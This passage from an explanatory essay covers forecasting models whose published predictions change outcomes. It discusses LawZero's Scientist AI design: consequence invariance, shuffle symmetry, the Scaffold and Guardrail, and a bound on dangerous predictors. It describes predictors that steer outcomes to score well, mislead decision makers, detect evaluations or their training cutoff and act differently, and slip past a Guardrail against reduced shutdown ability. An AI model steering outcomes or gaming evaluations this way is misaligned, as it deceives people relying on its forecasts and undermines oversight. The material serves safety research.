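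A hold-out group would reveal the harm at the cancer centre. Held-out patients with fast-growing tumours would still get radiotherapy, and half of them would survive six months, compared with 30% of similar patients whose treatment depended on the model. But a model retrained on the hold-out group would still predict 50% survival for these patients, so the centre's rule would still deny them treatment. The training data would be unaffected by the model's predictions, and the new prediction would be correct for survival under the old policy, but the doctors need to know how much difference radiotherapy makes.

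Balcarcel and colleagues describe models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. With such a model, the centre could estimate that radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points for one group and nothing for the other. Ideally the model would learn this from randomised trials. If it learns from ordinary records, the developer has to assume that the data include every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Either way, the model has to learn from what happened after people acted, including when they acted on a prediction, and outcome blinding would discard many of those records.

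## Allowing data about consequences while forbidding reward for them

Consequence invariance allows the records that outcome blinding removes, and restricts only what training may reward. Bengio and colleagues wrote the rule for Scientist AI, a system that LawZero is designing around a single predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still under construction, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal safety argument that rests on assumptions.

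### A posterior from a fixed dataset

LawZero plans to train the predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. The developer starts with a prior, P₀, which gives some probability to each of a vast number of causal models. Each causal model specifies what every event depends on. The developer then fixes a dataset, Dₙ, and shifts weight towards the models that explain it well. The posterior is

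Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Two causal models of the newspaper's bank are equally likely at the start. In one, depositors ignore the paper and a run happens in 40% of weeks. In the other, the chance of a run is f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q, where q is the printed forecast. The dataset covers 20 weeks in which the paper printed 0, with 4 runs, and 20 weeks in which it printed 0.8, with 12 runs. These results are about 32 times as probable under the second model as under the first, so the second model's posterior probability is about 97%. This update relies entirely on what happened after forecasts were released, but it would be the same whether the person calculating it wanted bank runs or dreaded them.

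Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly for a realistic number of models, so training approximates it, using a loss that is zero when every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise.

Before training, the developer marks each record as either a direct observation or something that a named source said. The dataset then records "The newspaper printed 0.7 on Monday" as a fact about the newspaper, and the predictor has to infer whether 0.7 was right. A model trained on the raw text might copy the forecast. Bengio and colleagues also start from random weights instead of an existing language model. They do this because of how the predictor learns the meaning of factual statements, but it also removes a possible source of outcome feedback, since developers usually finish training a language model by rewarding answers that people liked.

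### What training may not use

The central rule, Requirement 3.36 of the paper, is that the objective, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions may not depend on the effects that releasing the predictor's answers had, or on the effects anyone predicts or wants it to have.

A developer who keeps the saved version with the best live Brier score breaks the rule by using realised consequences. A developer can also break it without releasing anything. Suppose the developer simulates the depositors with a second model and penalises every forecast that makes them panic. Even if all the training records dated from 1913, the predictor would still learn to choose forecasts for their effects. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview of the project, therefore excludes objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance, as well as ordinary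 reinforcement learning on outcomes. A bonus given to low forecasts because they are good for banks would also break the rule, since it rewards a desired consequence.

The developer may still train the predictor on questions about consequences. The developer may penalise it for misjudging what depositors would do after a forecast of 0.7, but not for what depositors actually do after it issues that forecast itself. When choosing among saved versions of the predictor, the developer may use only measurements on the fixed dataset.

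### Shuffling the future

A rule about code can miss an indirect reward, so Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Fornasiere and colleagues informally describe the idea behind it as a goal breaking a symmetry. A chess engine, for example, treats winning and losing differently. By the same standard, a classifier trained in the usual way has no goal, but one trained with errors on one class counted twice has a slight preference.

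The definition uses reshuffled futures. Call a complete history of the world, past and future, ω. A shuffle σ exchanges histories for one another, subject to two conditions:

- ω and σ(ω) have the same past, where the past includes the dataset and anything that could have caused it;
- every event E has the same prior probability after the shuffle, so P₀(σE) = P₀(E).

The predictor's released answers are part of the future, so a shuffle may change them. We write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q answers its shuffled version. The definition has three parts.

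| What is invariant | Condition for every shuffle σ |
|---|---|
| A predictor Q | Q(y given x) = Q(σy given σx) |
| A training objective J | J(Q) = J(σQ) |
| A training process | A step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as a step from σQ to σQ′ |

If somebody will toss a fair coin next week, exchanging heads for tails in every history leaves the past and the prior unchanged, so the exchange is a legitimate shuffle. An invariant predictor must therefore give heads and tails the same probability. An invariant objective must penalise an answer of 0.6 for heads as much as an answer of 0.4, and an invariant training process must be equally likely to drift towards either answer.

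If a run has a 40% chance, exchanging "run" for "no run" would change the prior, so that exchange isn't allowed. But suppose the week's luck comes down to a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, with a run if the number is 4 or less. Exchanging 1 and 10 leaves the prior unchanged, so it is allowed. It turns the event "run" into "the number is 2, 3, 4 or 10", and an invariant predictor has to give both events the same probability. Bengio and colleagues build independent, evenly distributed noise into every causal model, which guarantees many shuffles of this kind.

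The posterior passes the test, and the proof is short. The dataset lies in the past, so a shuffle leaves it alone and σDₙ = Dₙ. Therefore

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and σDₙ) / P₀(σx and σDₙ).

Both the top and the bottom of this fraction are prior probabilities of shuffled events. Shuffling doesn't change prior probabilities, so the fraction equals

P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

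Passing the test doesn't show that a predictor is accurate, since one that answers 0.5 to everything also passes. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly fail, because its errors will be lopsided by chance. The March overview required invariance of the predictor itself as well as of each update, but the July paper requires it only of the objective and the training process.

To connect the definition to the plain rule, Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that prefers one outcome to another fails the test. Say the developer profits if next week's coin lands heads, and somehow the answers of predictor Q₁ make heads more likely while those of Q₂ make tails more likely. The two are equally accurate, but the objective gives Q₁ the lower loss because of the profit. After exchanging heads and tails, σQ₂ is the one that favours heads, so it gets a lower loss than σQ₁. If the objective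 were invariant, this would give

J(Q₂) = J(σQ₂) < J(σQ₁) = J(Q₁) < J(Q₂),

which is impossible.

### A random walk that follows its forecasts

The paper's main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. Before each step, the predictor releases a probability q that the marker will move right. The marker then moves right with probability q, except that the chance never goes below 1/4 or above 3/4. (The paper prints the inequality in the formula the other way round, but its claim that forecasts in this range come true needs the version given here.)

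Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-consistent, so a predictor can give an honest forecast at each step and still steer the marker anywhere. To bring it to 10, the predictor forecasts 0.75 when the marker is below 10 and 0.25 when it is above. Starting from 0, the marker takes 20 steps on average to reach 10. If the forecast at 10 is 0.5, the marker then spends about 78% of its time within one step of 10. Checking the forecasts against the results would reveal nothing wrong with them.

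The shuffle that detects this swaps left and right for every future step, like a mirror, and replaces each released forecast q with 1 − q. A marker that starts at 0 and would have reached 7 reaches −7 instead. If the predictor is invariant, its forecasts of a step to the right at positions z and −z must add up to 1.

| What the forecasts do | At −15 | At −5 | At 0 | At 5 | At 15 | Passes the mirror test? |
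|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Push towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Push towards the nearer of −10 and 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Don't push | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Pushing towards 10 fails because the forecasts at −5 and 5 add up to 1.5. Pushing towards 0 passes because the mirror leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues note that the symmetry doesn't rule out pushing towards a target that it doesn't move. In a second example, they put the marker on a circle and spin it to a random starting point after the predictor's release. They conclude that, because all positions are then interchangeable, an invariant predictor can't drive the marker towards any particular one.

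The mirror test also misses the incentive that matters most for ordinary predictors, which is to make outcomes easier to predict. When an event's true probability matches the forecast q, the expected Brier loss on each step is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 but about 0.19 for 0.25 or 0.75. Rewarding live accuracy would therefore encourage pushing at every position. But a predictor and its mirror image get the same live score, so an objective based on live scores passes the mirror test even though it breaks Requirement 3.36. Other shuffles may catch it if the predictor's language contains the odd questions they produce, such as whether a random number will be 2, 3, 4 or 10. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence on the available questions a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

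### What the definition leaves open

Invariance depends on the prior. The mirror counts as a shuffle only because the example's prior assigns equal probability to every possible released forecast. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the released predictor pushing the marker towards 10, the posterior would also predict that the marker was heading for 10. The posterior always satisfies the definition of invariance, so a predictor that pushed the marker there would satisfy it too. Bengio and colleagues note a version of this problem in a footnote and conclude that any definition that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

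The test is also hard to apply. To show that a predictor fails, an inspector has to find a shuffle that moves the event and preserves everything else that the prior implies. This is easy for a marker on a line, but for a real bank the shuffle would have to preserve the logic of an entire economy, and two futures that look like mirror images to an inspector may differ in some way that matters under the prior. Bengio and colleagues accept that black-box behaviour can hardly certify the requirement, and they think the requirement may eventually need a weaker substitute. If the past already settles a future event, no shuffle can move it, so the test does not cover it.

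Instead of testing whether an objective is invariant, a developer can build an invariant one by averaging the loss over many questions and giving each question the same weight as its shuffled versions. But an invariant objective does not guarantee an invariant training process. When a neural network learns one answer, its answers to similarly worded questions change too, and its answers to the shuffled versions may not change symmetrically.

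Nobody has worked out exactly how the formal property relates to Requirement 3.36. The coin argument covers one kind of violation, a preference between equally likely outcomes, but the live-accuracy reward in the random walk is a different kind. Requirement 3.36 is more useful to an auditor than the formal property because it applies to code and decisions that people can inspect.

### Forecasting what an answer would do

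A predictor trained this way should still be able to estimate what depositors would do if the newspaper printed 0.7. LawZero expects this ability to come from learning how the world works in general, since a released forecast is one more cause with effects. The developer therefore trains the predictor on questions about interventions, which take the form

Q(run | do(print 0.7)).

The word "do" distinguishes choosing to print a forecast from learning that it was printed. A careful newspaper prints 0.7 mostly for banks with bad accounts. Runs might follow 80% of those forecasts because the banks were weak, even though printing 0.7 for the bank in the example would lead to a run only 55% of the time. Learning that the paper printed 0.7 is evidence about the bank's past accounts, but deciding to print it is not, so an intervention may change only the predictor's estimates of future events.

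Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the difference with practice questions generated from pieces of causal models. They also suggest staging small situations in which a forecast influences its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues phrase the questions as "what would happen if you were to output q?", for several values of q, and admit that evaluating the answers accurately is an open problem.

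These questions could reintroduce an incentive to steer. If training simulates the release of an answer and scores the answer against the predicted chance of a run, the slope of the Brier loss has the same steering term as for a real release, which rewards the predictor for influencing the simulated depositors. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal from passing through a simulated release. The computer treats that predicted chance as a constant when it calculates the slope, so only the accuracy term remains.

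They also describe a way to divide the whole objective:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Here Q_past stands for the predictor's explanations of the dataset, such as how strongly depositors react to forecasts, and Q_future for its answers about what will happen. The symbol sg means "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat something as a constant. Suppose the predictor's explanation implies that a printed 0.7 leads to a run 55% of the time, but its direct answer is 30%. Training could remove this disagreement by raising the answer or by lowering the estimate of how nervous depositors are, but the stop-gradient allows only the first. Only the dataset can change the explanation, so the estimate of depositors' nervousness can't be shifted by what it implies for the future.

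Bengio and colleagues say that this division is enough to satisfy Requirement 3.36, but they haven't analysed whether it satisfies the formal definition. The division also relies on future events following the same causal mechanisms as past ones. That assumption is safe for falling objects but less safe for depositors who are reading an AI system's forecast for the first time.

### Choosing which answer to release

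A program separate from the predictor, called the Scaffold, chooses what to publish. It queries the predictor about what would happen after various answers and looks for one that is self-consistent by the predictor's estimates. For the newspaper's forecast about the bank, the Scaffold prints 0.4 straight away, whereas with ordinary retraining the newspaper would print several wrong forecasts first.

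When more than one answer is self-consistent, the program needs a way to choose between them. LawZero's recommendation for how to do this changed during 2026. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least about the future. By July, Bengio and colleagues allowed the Scaffold to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, provided that the criterion is explicit and audited. They also accept criteria such as calibration on the fixed dataset, fixed sets of test questions and how close an answer is to being self-consistent.

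The two approaches can give very different results. On the bank-run curve with self-consistent answers at 10%, 60% and 90%, the answer that commits least is presumably 60%, the one nearest to even odds. A Scaffold that counts a bank run as harm would print 10%. The July version is clearly better for the depositors, but the system as a whole then picks forecasts for their effects. This stays within the rule because people wrote the criterion down and can inspect it, and because its results never enter the predictor's training.

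Explicit criteria can also conflict. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold may release the one that comes closest. In the earlier example, the epidemic has a 60% chance if the published forecast is below 0.5 and a 20% chance otherwise. A forecast of 0.499 is off by about 10 points, and a forecast of 0.5 is off by 30. A Scaffold that minimises error will publish 0.499 and leave the public unvaccinated. One that minimises harm will publish at least 0.5 and be wrong by 30 points or more. Training the predictor honestly doesn't settle which criterion the agency should prefer.

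The Scaffold can also withhold its answer, q. It queries the predictor for the probability of a harmful event if q is released and if nothing is released, and withholds q if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit. In the bank example, a run has a 25% chance if the newspaper prints nothing and a 40% chance if it prints the honest forecast of 0.4. Printing the forecast therefore doubles the odds of a run from 1/3 to 2/3, which raises the log-odds by about 0.69. The newspaper would leave a blank if the limit were 0.5 but print the forecast if it were 1. This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that other cases need a separate analysis, and the epidemic is one of them, since silence leaves the risk at 60%.

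*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects to leaving any choice to the system or its auditors, because a capable system could learn to manipulate any rule used to make that choice. It instead proposes a range of probabilities fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. Under a mild assumption about how people respond to such ranges, one end is the chance of the event when the system gives no information, and the other is the self-consistent answer reached by starting from that chance and repeatedly updating. For the newspaper's bank, the range is 25% to 40%.

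However, the basic rule can miss a possible outcome. For example, the bank fails 10% of the time if the printed forecast is below 30%, and 98% of the time otherwise. Updating that starts at 10% stays there, so the rule reports only 10% and doesn't show that a panic is possible. A variant that must include every self-consistent answer would report a range from 10% to 98%. This range gives fair warning of a panic, but depositors who read it might well panic.

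### Where the three rules overlap

Each training run of Scientist AI uses a dataset that the developer fixed beforehand. Within one run, consequence invariance therefore looks much like past-only training with a very recent cutoff, but the two rules treat several common practices differently.

| Practice | Outcome blinding | Past-only training | Consequence invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from what followed an older model's released forecasts | Forbids it | Allows it before the cutoff | Allows it |
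| Learning from new outcomes after hidden answers | Allows it if withholding is part of the method | Forbids it | Allows it in the next run |
| Choosing a saved version by its live accuracy | Forbids it if "training" includes this choice | Doesn't cover it | Forbids it |
| Penalising answers that a simulation predicts would cause panic | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it | Forbids it |

A developer can also combine rules. For example, training only on records from before 2020 and banning rewards for predicted consequences would satisfy both past-only training and consequence invariance. Adding consequence invariance to a data rule removes no further records, and it rules out rewards for simulated effects, which the data rule alone would allow.

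The comparison with past-only training holds only for a single run, because the cutoff moves forward with each new dataset. The requirement sets no minimum length for a run, so a developer who started a new one every night would come close to continuous retraining on fixed labels.

### What happens over a chain of runs

If the developer only adds records between runs and never compares predictors by their results, no run rewards steering, for the same reason that periodic retraining doesn't. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that the current run doesn't reward a predictor for influencing the collection of future data.

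A chain of retrained predictors can still cause harm when none of them is rewarded for consequences. For example, suppose a newspaper covers ten banks a year and prints last year's failure rate as this year's forecast, starting at 10%. Depositors panic if the forecast is 30% or higher. In any year without a panic, there is a 7% chance that three or more banks fail by bad luck. The next forecast is then at least 30%, depositors panic, and nearly every bank fails. The forecast would drop below 30% again only after a year in which at most two banks failed. Since each bank has a 98% chance of failing during a panic, the probability of such a year is about one in a trillion. After ten rounds of retraining, it is more likely than not that the forecasts have set off a panic that recurs every year.

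The panic in this example lasts because its outcomes are so predictable that chance almost never disturbs them, even though nobody selected a predictor for anything. Repeated retraining can therefore drift towards predictable outcomes without the reward for steering that usually explains such a drift.

Learning about consequences can help end a self-fulfilling high forecast that simple retraining would perpetuate. Under Bengio and colleagues' plan, each new dataset contains the old one, so it keeps the records of the calm years. A predictor that knows which forecast the newspaper printed each year can report that printing 10% leads to a 10% failure rate and printing 98% leads to 98%. The Scaffold can then return to 10%. But this depends on the newspaper having once printed low forecasts. If it had printed only high ones from the start, the dataset would not show how depositors react to a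 low forecast, and the predictor would have to infer their reaction from other evidence.

Records of different forecasts are also useful only if the differences aren't all due to the banks themselves. If the paper always printed high forecasts for weak banks and low ones for strong banks, the developer couldn't use the dataset to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the bank's accounts. The developer would need some forecasts that varied for reasons unrelated to the banks, or a trustworthy assumption about what else affected the outcomes.

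Developers reintroduce a reward for steering when they use live results to decide how to set up the next training run. Between runs, a developer may change the network's size, the prior, the mix of training questions or the method for labelling records. Each run on its own can satisfy Requirement 3.36 even if the developer keeps only the changes that led to better live scores. This is the same kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied inside a computer, but people carry it out at a yearly meeting.

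The effect can build up quickly. Suppose that 1% of the training recipes in a large industry produce alarming forecasts for banks with a panic threshold, and that these forecasts always get better live scores. Every year, each developer compares its recipe with that of one randomly chosen competitor and adopts whichever scored better. The share of alarming recipes roughly doubles each year at first, reaching 27% after five years and 72% after seven. Every developer could still truthfully tell an inspector that no training run had used a live outcome as a reward.

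Whether the rule forbids this depends on which part of the paper one reads. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariant training has no loop in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors, which would rule out the yearly meeting. But Requirement 3.36 itself mentions only the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions within a training process. Their bound on the chance of producing a dangerous predictor also concerns a single training run.

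The formal definition does not help here because it takes the prior as given. If the developer tunes the prior until live scores improve, the new posterior is still invariant relative to the new prior. Bengio and colleagues assume that the developer chooses the prior and the data for purely epistemic reasons, and their argument does not cover deliberate engineering of either. Gradual tuning by well-meaning engineers is a more ordinary danger and harder to notice.

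Tools can create the same problem within a single system. The Scaffold may search databases or run simulations for the predictor, and the developer may train a component to choose which searches to make. Bengio and colleagues would reward that component only when a search brings the predictor's answers closer to the posterior, never for what happened after a release. They say that training the predictor through live interaction, with feedback on the results, would bring back the selection pressure their design is meant to exclude.

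A strict ban on using live evidence between runs would be impractical. If a hospital discovers that its new risk score is badly wrong for children, the developer has to be able to withdraw the method that produced it. One compromise is to let live results trigger an investigation or a withdrawal, but to choose the replacement using fixed data or answers that nobody saw. Withdrawal is still a form of selection, and a self-fulfilling predictor is less likely to trigger it because its errors don't show. An auditor judging a series of runs therefore needs a log of every change between them, including the methods the developer dropped and the evidence that led to each decision.

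## Whether a predictor trained without outcome feedback can still steer

All three rules are meant to stop training from rewarding a predictor for steering. Even a rule that works perfectly does not determine what the predictor will do once people read its answers, because its answers changed nothing during training.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that training a language model on historical data doesn't determine whether it will account for the influence of its own answers. Its answers never influenced that data, so training doesn't teach it to take their influence into account. But the data also contains no case in which an answer would be expected to influence an event and didn't, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore that influence either. What it does after release depends on how it generalises.

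In the newspaper example, runs happen in 25% of weeks when the newspaper prints nothing, and with probability f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q when it prints q. Suppose a developer trains a predictor only on events whose probability doesn't depend on the predictor's answer. Each of the following predictors fits that data equally well.

| What the predictor reports | Answer if the chance is fixed at 30% | Answer for the newspaper's bank | Chance of a run afterwards |
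|---|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody reads the answer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 32.5% |
| The chance if the newspaper prints an older model's forecast of 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 45% |
| A self-consistent answer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 40% |
| The answer with the lowest expected Brier loss | 0.30 | 0 | 20% |

Their answers agree on every training question, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Researchers call a problem underspecified when the training data doesn't determine which of several solutions a model will learn.

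*Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls a predictor consequence-aware if it takes the effect of its own answer into account. The predictors that answer 0.25 and 0.50 don't do this, so they are consequence-blind. The predictors that answer 0.40 and 0 are both consequence-aware, but only the one that answers 0 is steering.

The objection is weaker against withheld-prediction training. After the model answers live questions, this method randomly selects some of the answers to hide and trains only on those questions. A predictor that steers the bank by answering 0 therefore also answers 0 in the hidden cases, where that answer scores badly. Rubi and Johannes note that this method may produce a different model from training on historical data, because most of the answers would have influenced the world if the draw hadn't hidden them. The objection keeps its full strength for questions that never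 enter the draw, such as epidemic warnings that a health agency can't safely withhold.

Consequence invariance lets a predictor learn the curve f, but a predictor that has learned f can compute any answer in the table.

### Which predictor training is likely to favour

The best argument that training favours honest predictors is that they are simpler. Rubi and Johannes point out that an honest predictor and one that maximises its expected score both have to estimate probabilities. The honest predictor then reports its estimate, while the other still has to calculate which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, this extra calculation never changes the answer during training, so learning it doesn't improve a model's score.

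A predictor that maximises its expected score differs from an honest one when there are several self-consistent answers. In their example, a forecast of 80% for an event leads to an 80% chance, and a forecast of 30% leads to a 30% chance. The expected Brier losses are 0.16 and 0.21, so the score-maximising predictor picks 80%. The honest predictor has no preference between the two and chooses in some other way, perhaps by taking whichever answer it reaches first.

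There is also a simplicity argument against expecting consequence-blindness. A model that understands the world well predicts events from their causes, and a published forecast is one of those causes, so a consequence-blind model has to make an exception for its own answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several kinds of influence that the exception would have to cover: people react to the answer, other AI systems may anticipate it, similar models may give matching answers, and an answer can change which questions people ask next. The paper therefore considers it unclear whether realistic training would favour consequence-blindness. Rubi and Johannes think a fully blind predictor is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make one more likely.

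The training text may also teach a model to think about its readers. Historical records contain many examples of people reasoning about what will happen once they publish their forecasts, and a model that has learned this reasoning could apply it to its own forecasts.

These arguments can both be right, because they concern different properties: whether a predictor reports its estimate or looks for a high-scoring answer (the argument for honesty), and whether that estimate includes the effect of the answer (the argument against blindness). If both are right, the most likely result is a predictor that accounts for its own influence and reports honestly. For the newspaper, it would answer 0.4, which is much better than 0. But for the bank with a panic threshold, 10% and 98% are both self-consistent, so an accident of training would determine which one it reports, and therefore whether the bank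 survives.

The argument for honesty is weakest for models that search. One way Hudson says steering can arise without deliberate training is that a model considers several answers and picks the one with the best expected score. Such a model already does the extra calculation, so honesty is no longer simpler. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by telling a language model to reason step by step about which forecast will get the best Brier score. Giving that instruction amounts to telling the model to steer when the question is live, though it is harmless on old questions.

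Training also does not determine how far ahead a predictor looks. Rubi and Johannes compare a predictor that maximises its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer with one that minimises its total inaccuracy. The two behave identically on a fixed set of questions, but after release the first would benefit from receiving many easy questions and the second from receiving no questions at all. Either could give a misleading answer now to influence what people ask later. A myopic predictor, which optimises only its answer to the current question, would not do this. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that training produces myopic predictors by default, but know of no way to check this or to make it more likely.

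They also distinguish between a predictor whose goal is to score well when it gives an answer and one whose goal is to have been right once the event is over. The difference doesn't matter if the predictor only answers questions about unrelated events. But if it later gets a chance to act, for example by advising the bank's managers, the second kind would use that chance to make its earlier forecast come true.

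A predictor could steer outcomes through models that resemble it. Suppose two newspapers use models trained in the same way, and one model predicts that its own answer will stay hidden while the other newspaper prints its model's forecast. If it also predicts that the two answers will match, it could pick an answer that would come true if the other newspaper printed it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore concludes that hiding a model's own answer is probably not enough, and that the model should predict a world without any powerful AI systems.

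### Fixing the problem in the question

When asking a question, developers might try to prevent steering by telling the model to assume that nobody will read its answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something unusual has happened, such as a hostile AI taking over. The paper suggests instead that people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model to assume that result. This assumption is less strange, but the approach only works if the model believes that the draw is random.

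Another approach is to ask only about the past, since an answer can't change an event that is already over. Past-only training doesn't ensure this, because people can still ask a model trained on data that ends in 2019 for next week's forecast, and publishing the answer could affect what happens. Even when the question is about the past, a model that treats that period as ongoing may choose an answer for its effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that this might be tolerable, because an answer chosen to be self-fulfilling in another time or another version of events may not have that effect in the real one.

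### Whether a model can tell that its cutoff has passed

A predictor could be honest about everything before its cutoff and behave differently afterwards if it can tell the two periods apart. Questions often include a date, which makes this easy. Even without one, a language model has reason to estimate when a text was written. It isn't trained on texts in date order, so, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out, it has to infer the date to predict the text well.

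The historical models that Luo and colleagues tested assigned lower probabilities to events after their training cutoffs. A low probability is therefore a rough clue that an event is recent, though the experiment doesn't show that any model uses this clue. A model that handles dates as well as GPT-5 did in Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman's tests can probably recognise that a question about next year is about a time after its training data ends.

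A predictor that can tell the periods apart won't necessarily treat them differently. A rule such as "report honestly until 2025, then steer" is more complicated than honesty, and nothing in ordinary training rewards it. The more plausible danger is a predictor that always follows a single rule, such as giving the answer that will score best. It behaves honestly in training because its answers can't influence outcomes there, and it starts to steer once they can, even if it doesn't recognise the cutoff.

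A predictor's ability to recognise when its answers have no influence is a bigger problem for testing. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. If an auditor uses only old questions, the predictor has an obvious clue that its answers won't influence anything, so honest answers to them are weak evidence that it will answer live questions honestly.

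### Whether removing the incentive removes steering

A developer may start from a model that has already learned to steer, perhaps because earlier training rewarded it for live results, so it matters whether further training that doesn't reward steering would remove the behavior. Hudson tested this with predictors that forecast the results of several possible actions.

Such a predictor can gain by misreporting, like the forecaster who misled a manager choosing between two projects. In Hudson's example, extra care in an intensive care unit would cut a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. If the predictor falsely predicts that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit withholds it, and the predictor's expected Brier loss falls from 0.16 to 0.09.

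The experiments used a small simulated world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true chance of each outcome after each action. The predictor, also a neural network, forecast the outcomes of all eight actions. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences then chose an action at random, with a higher chance of choosing actions whose forecasts it preferred. Hudson included the forecast's effect on this choice when computing the slope of the predictor's loss, so ordinary training rewarded steering directly.

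The alternative was zero-sum training, in which the predictor's score is its own accuracy minus an opponent's. Hudson tried two versions. In the exact version, the opponent was a fixed copy of the predictor that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from one model, and scored each against the other.

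In the first experiment, predictors trained without a zero-sum score became the most accurate about the action that the decision maker chose. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at about that point the decision maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself, because the worse a forecast for an action is, the more the predictor gains if nobody takes that action, and the forecast doesn't improve if nobody takes it. With both zero-sum versions, forecasts became more accurate for chosen and unchosen actions alike, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

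The second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer and compared three remedies. The first removed the incentive by leaving the prediction's effect on the decision maker's choice out of the gradient, which is equivalent to training on historical data. The other two were the zero-sum versions. The dropout version reduced steering faster than removing the incentive did, levelled off at a higher accuracy and gave the decision maker better results, all by statistically significant margins. The exact version did no better than removing the incentive.

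The algebra shows why. Let Dₐ be the probability that the decision maker chooses action a, ℓₐ the expected loss of the predictor's forecast for that action, and mₐ the opponent's. The zero-sum loss is the sum over actions of Dₐ(ℓₐ − mₐ), and its slope is

Σ Dₐℓₐ′ + Σ Dₐ′(ℓₐ − mₐ).

The first sum rewards accuracy and the second rewards influence over the choice. If the opponent makes the same forecasts as the predictor, ℓₐ equals mₐ, the second sum vanishes, and training proceeds as if the developer had removed the incentive to influence the choice. If their forecasts differ, the second sum rewards the more accurate of the two for getting its action chosen. Hudson suggests this reward may be what frees a predictor stuck with bad forecasts for actions nobody takes.

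A developer who follows consequence invariance couldn't use the dropout version as it stands, because it rewards forecasts for their effect on a simulated decision. The exact version would remove that reward, but it would then have no advantage over training on fixed labels.

Hudson repeated the experiments with the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, a different decision rule, more than two competing forecasts, and predictors first trained on historical data. None of these changes made a major difference. The results are therefore fairly robust within this artificial world, and they are a reason for developers of larger models not to assume that clean data will quickly remove a learned tendency to steer.

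The experiments don't show how likely a large language model is to start steering. Their predictors learned to steer because training pushed them to, whereas the objection from underspecification concerns models that were never pushed that way. A language model also has general knowledge about readers that it can apply to new situations, which the small networks lacked. This knowledge could make steering easier to learn and harder to remove. The model might also learn to stop steering only in the kinds of exercise that the developer used to correct it. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially ones with real data.

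### LawZero's bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues' loss is zero only for a predictor that matches the posterior on every question, including questions about what would follow each possible answer, so ideal training would fully determine the predictor's answers. Real training stops earlier, at one of a vast number of imperfect predictors. They answer the objection by arguing that very few of these would cause serious harm and that nothing in training favors those few.

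To define a dangerous predictor, the developer first describes a harmful event H, such as the system reducing people's ability to shut it down. The Scaffold's Guardrail withholds any answer that would make H much more likely by the predictor's own estimate. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the Guardrail in place, releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with releasing nothing. The limit applies to the whole period of use, and the probabilities come from the posterior.

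The bound says that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

C_bad × R_shell.

The factors are defined by sorting every network that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands of training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the most by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors in any band at any step. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 50 times as common, the chance of getting one is at most 50 in a million.

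The proof takes one line. Let A be the set of dangerous predictors, B a loss band, ν₀ the distribution of predictors before training, and νₜ the distribution after t steps. Then

νₜ(A) = Σ νₜ(A | B)νₜ(B) ≤ Σ C_bad ν₀(A | B)νₜ(B) ≤ C_bad R_shell,

where each sum runs over all the bands. The equality splits the chance of a dangerous predictor by band. The first inequality uses the definition of C_bad and the second that of R_shell, together with the fact that the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

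The proof doesn't limit the size of either factor. Suppose that in every band, one predictor in a million is dangerous before training, but training always finds a dangerous one. C_bad is then a million and the bound is 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once C_bad is assumed to be limited, and that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

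They argue that C_bad is small because of consequence invariance. If no part of training depends on the effects of releasing a predictor, training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, when they happen to share some property that it rewards. They argue that R_shell is small because the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. A predictor can be somewhat wrong in an enormous number of ways, and only a tiny fraction of these would repeatedly hide the same danger from the Guardrail.

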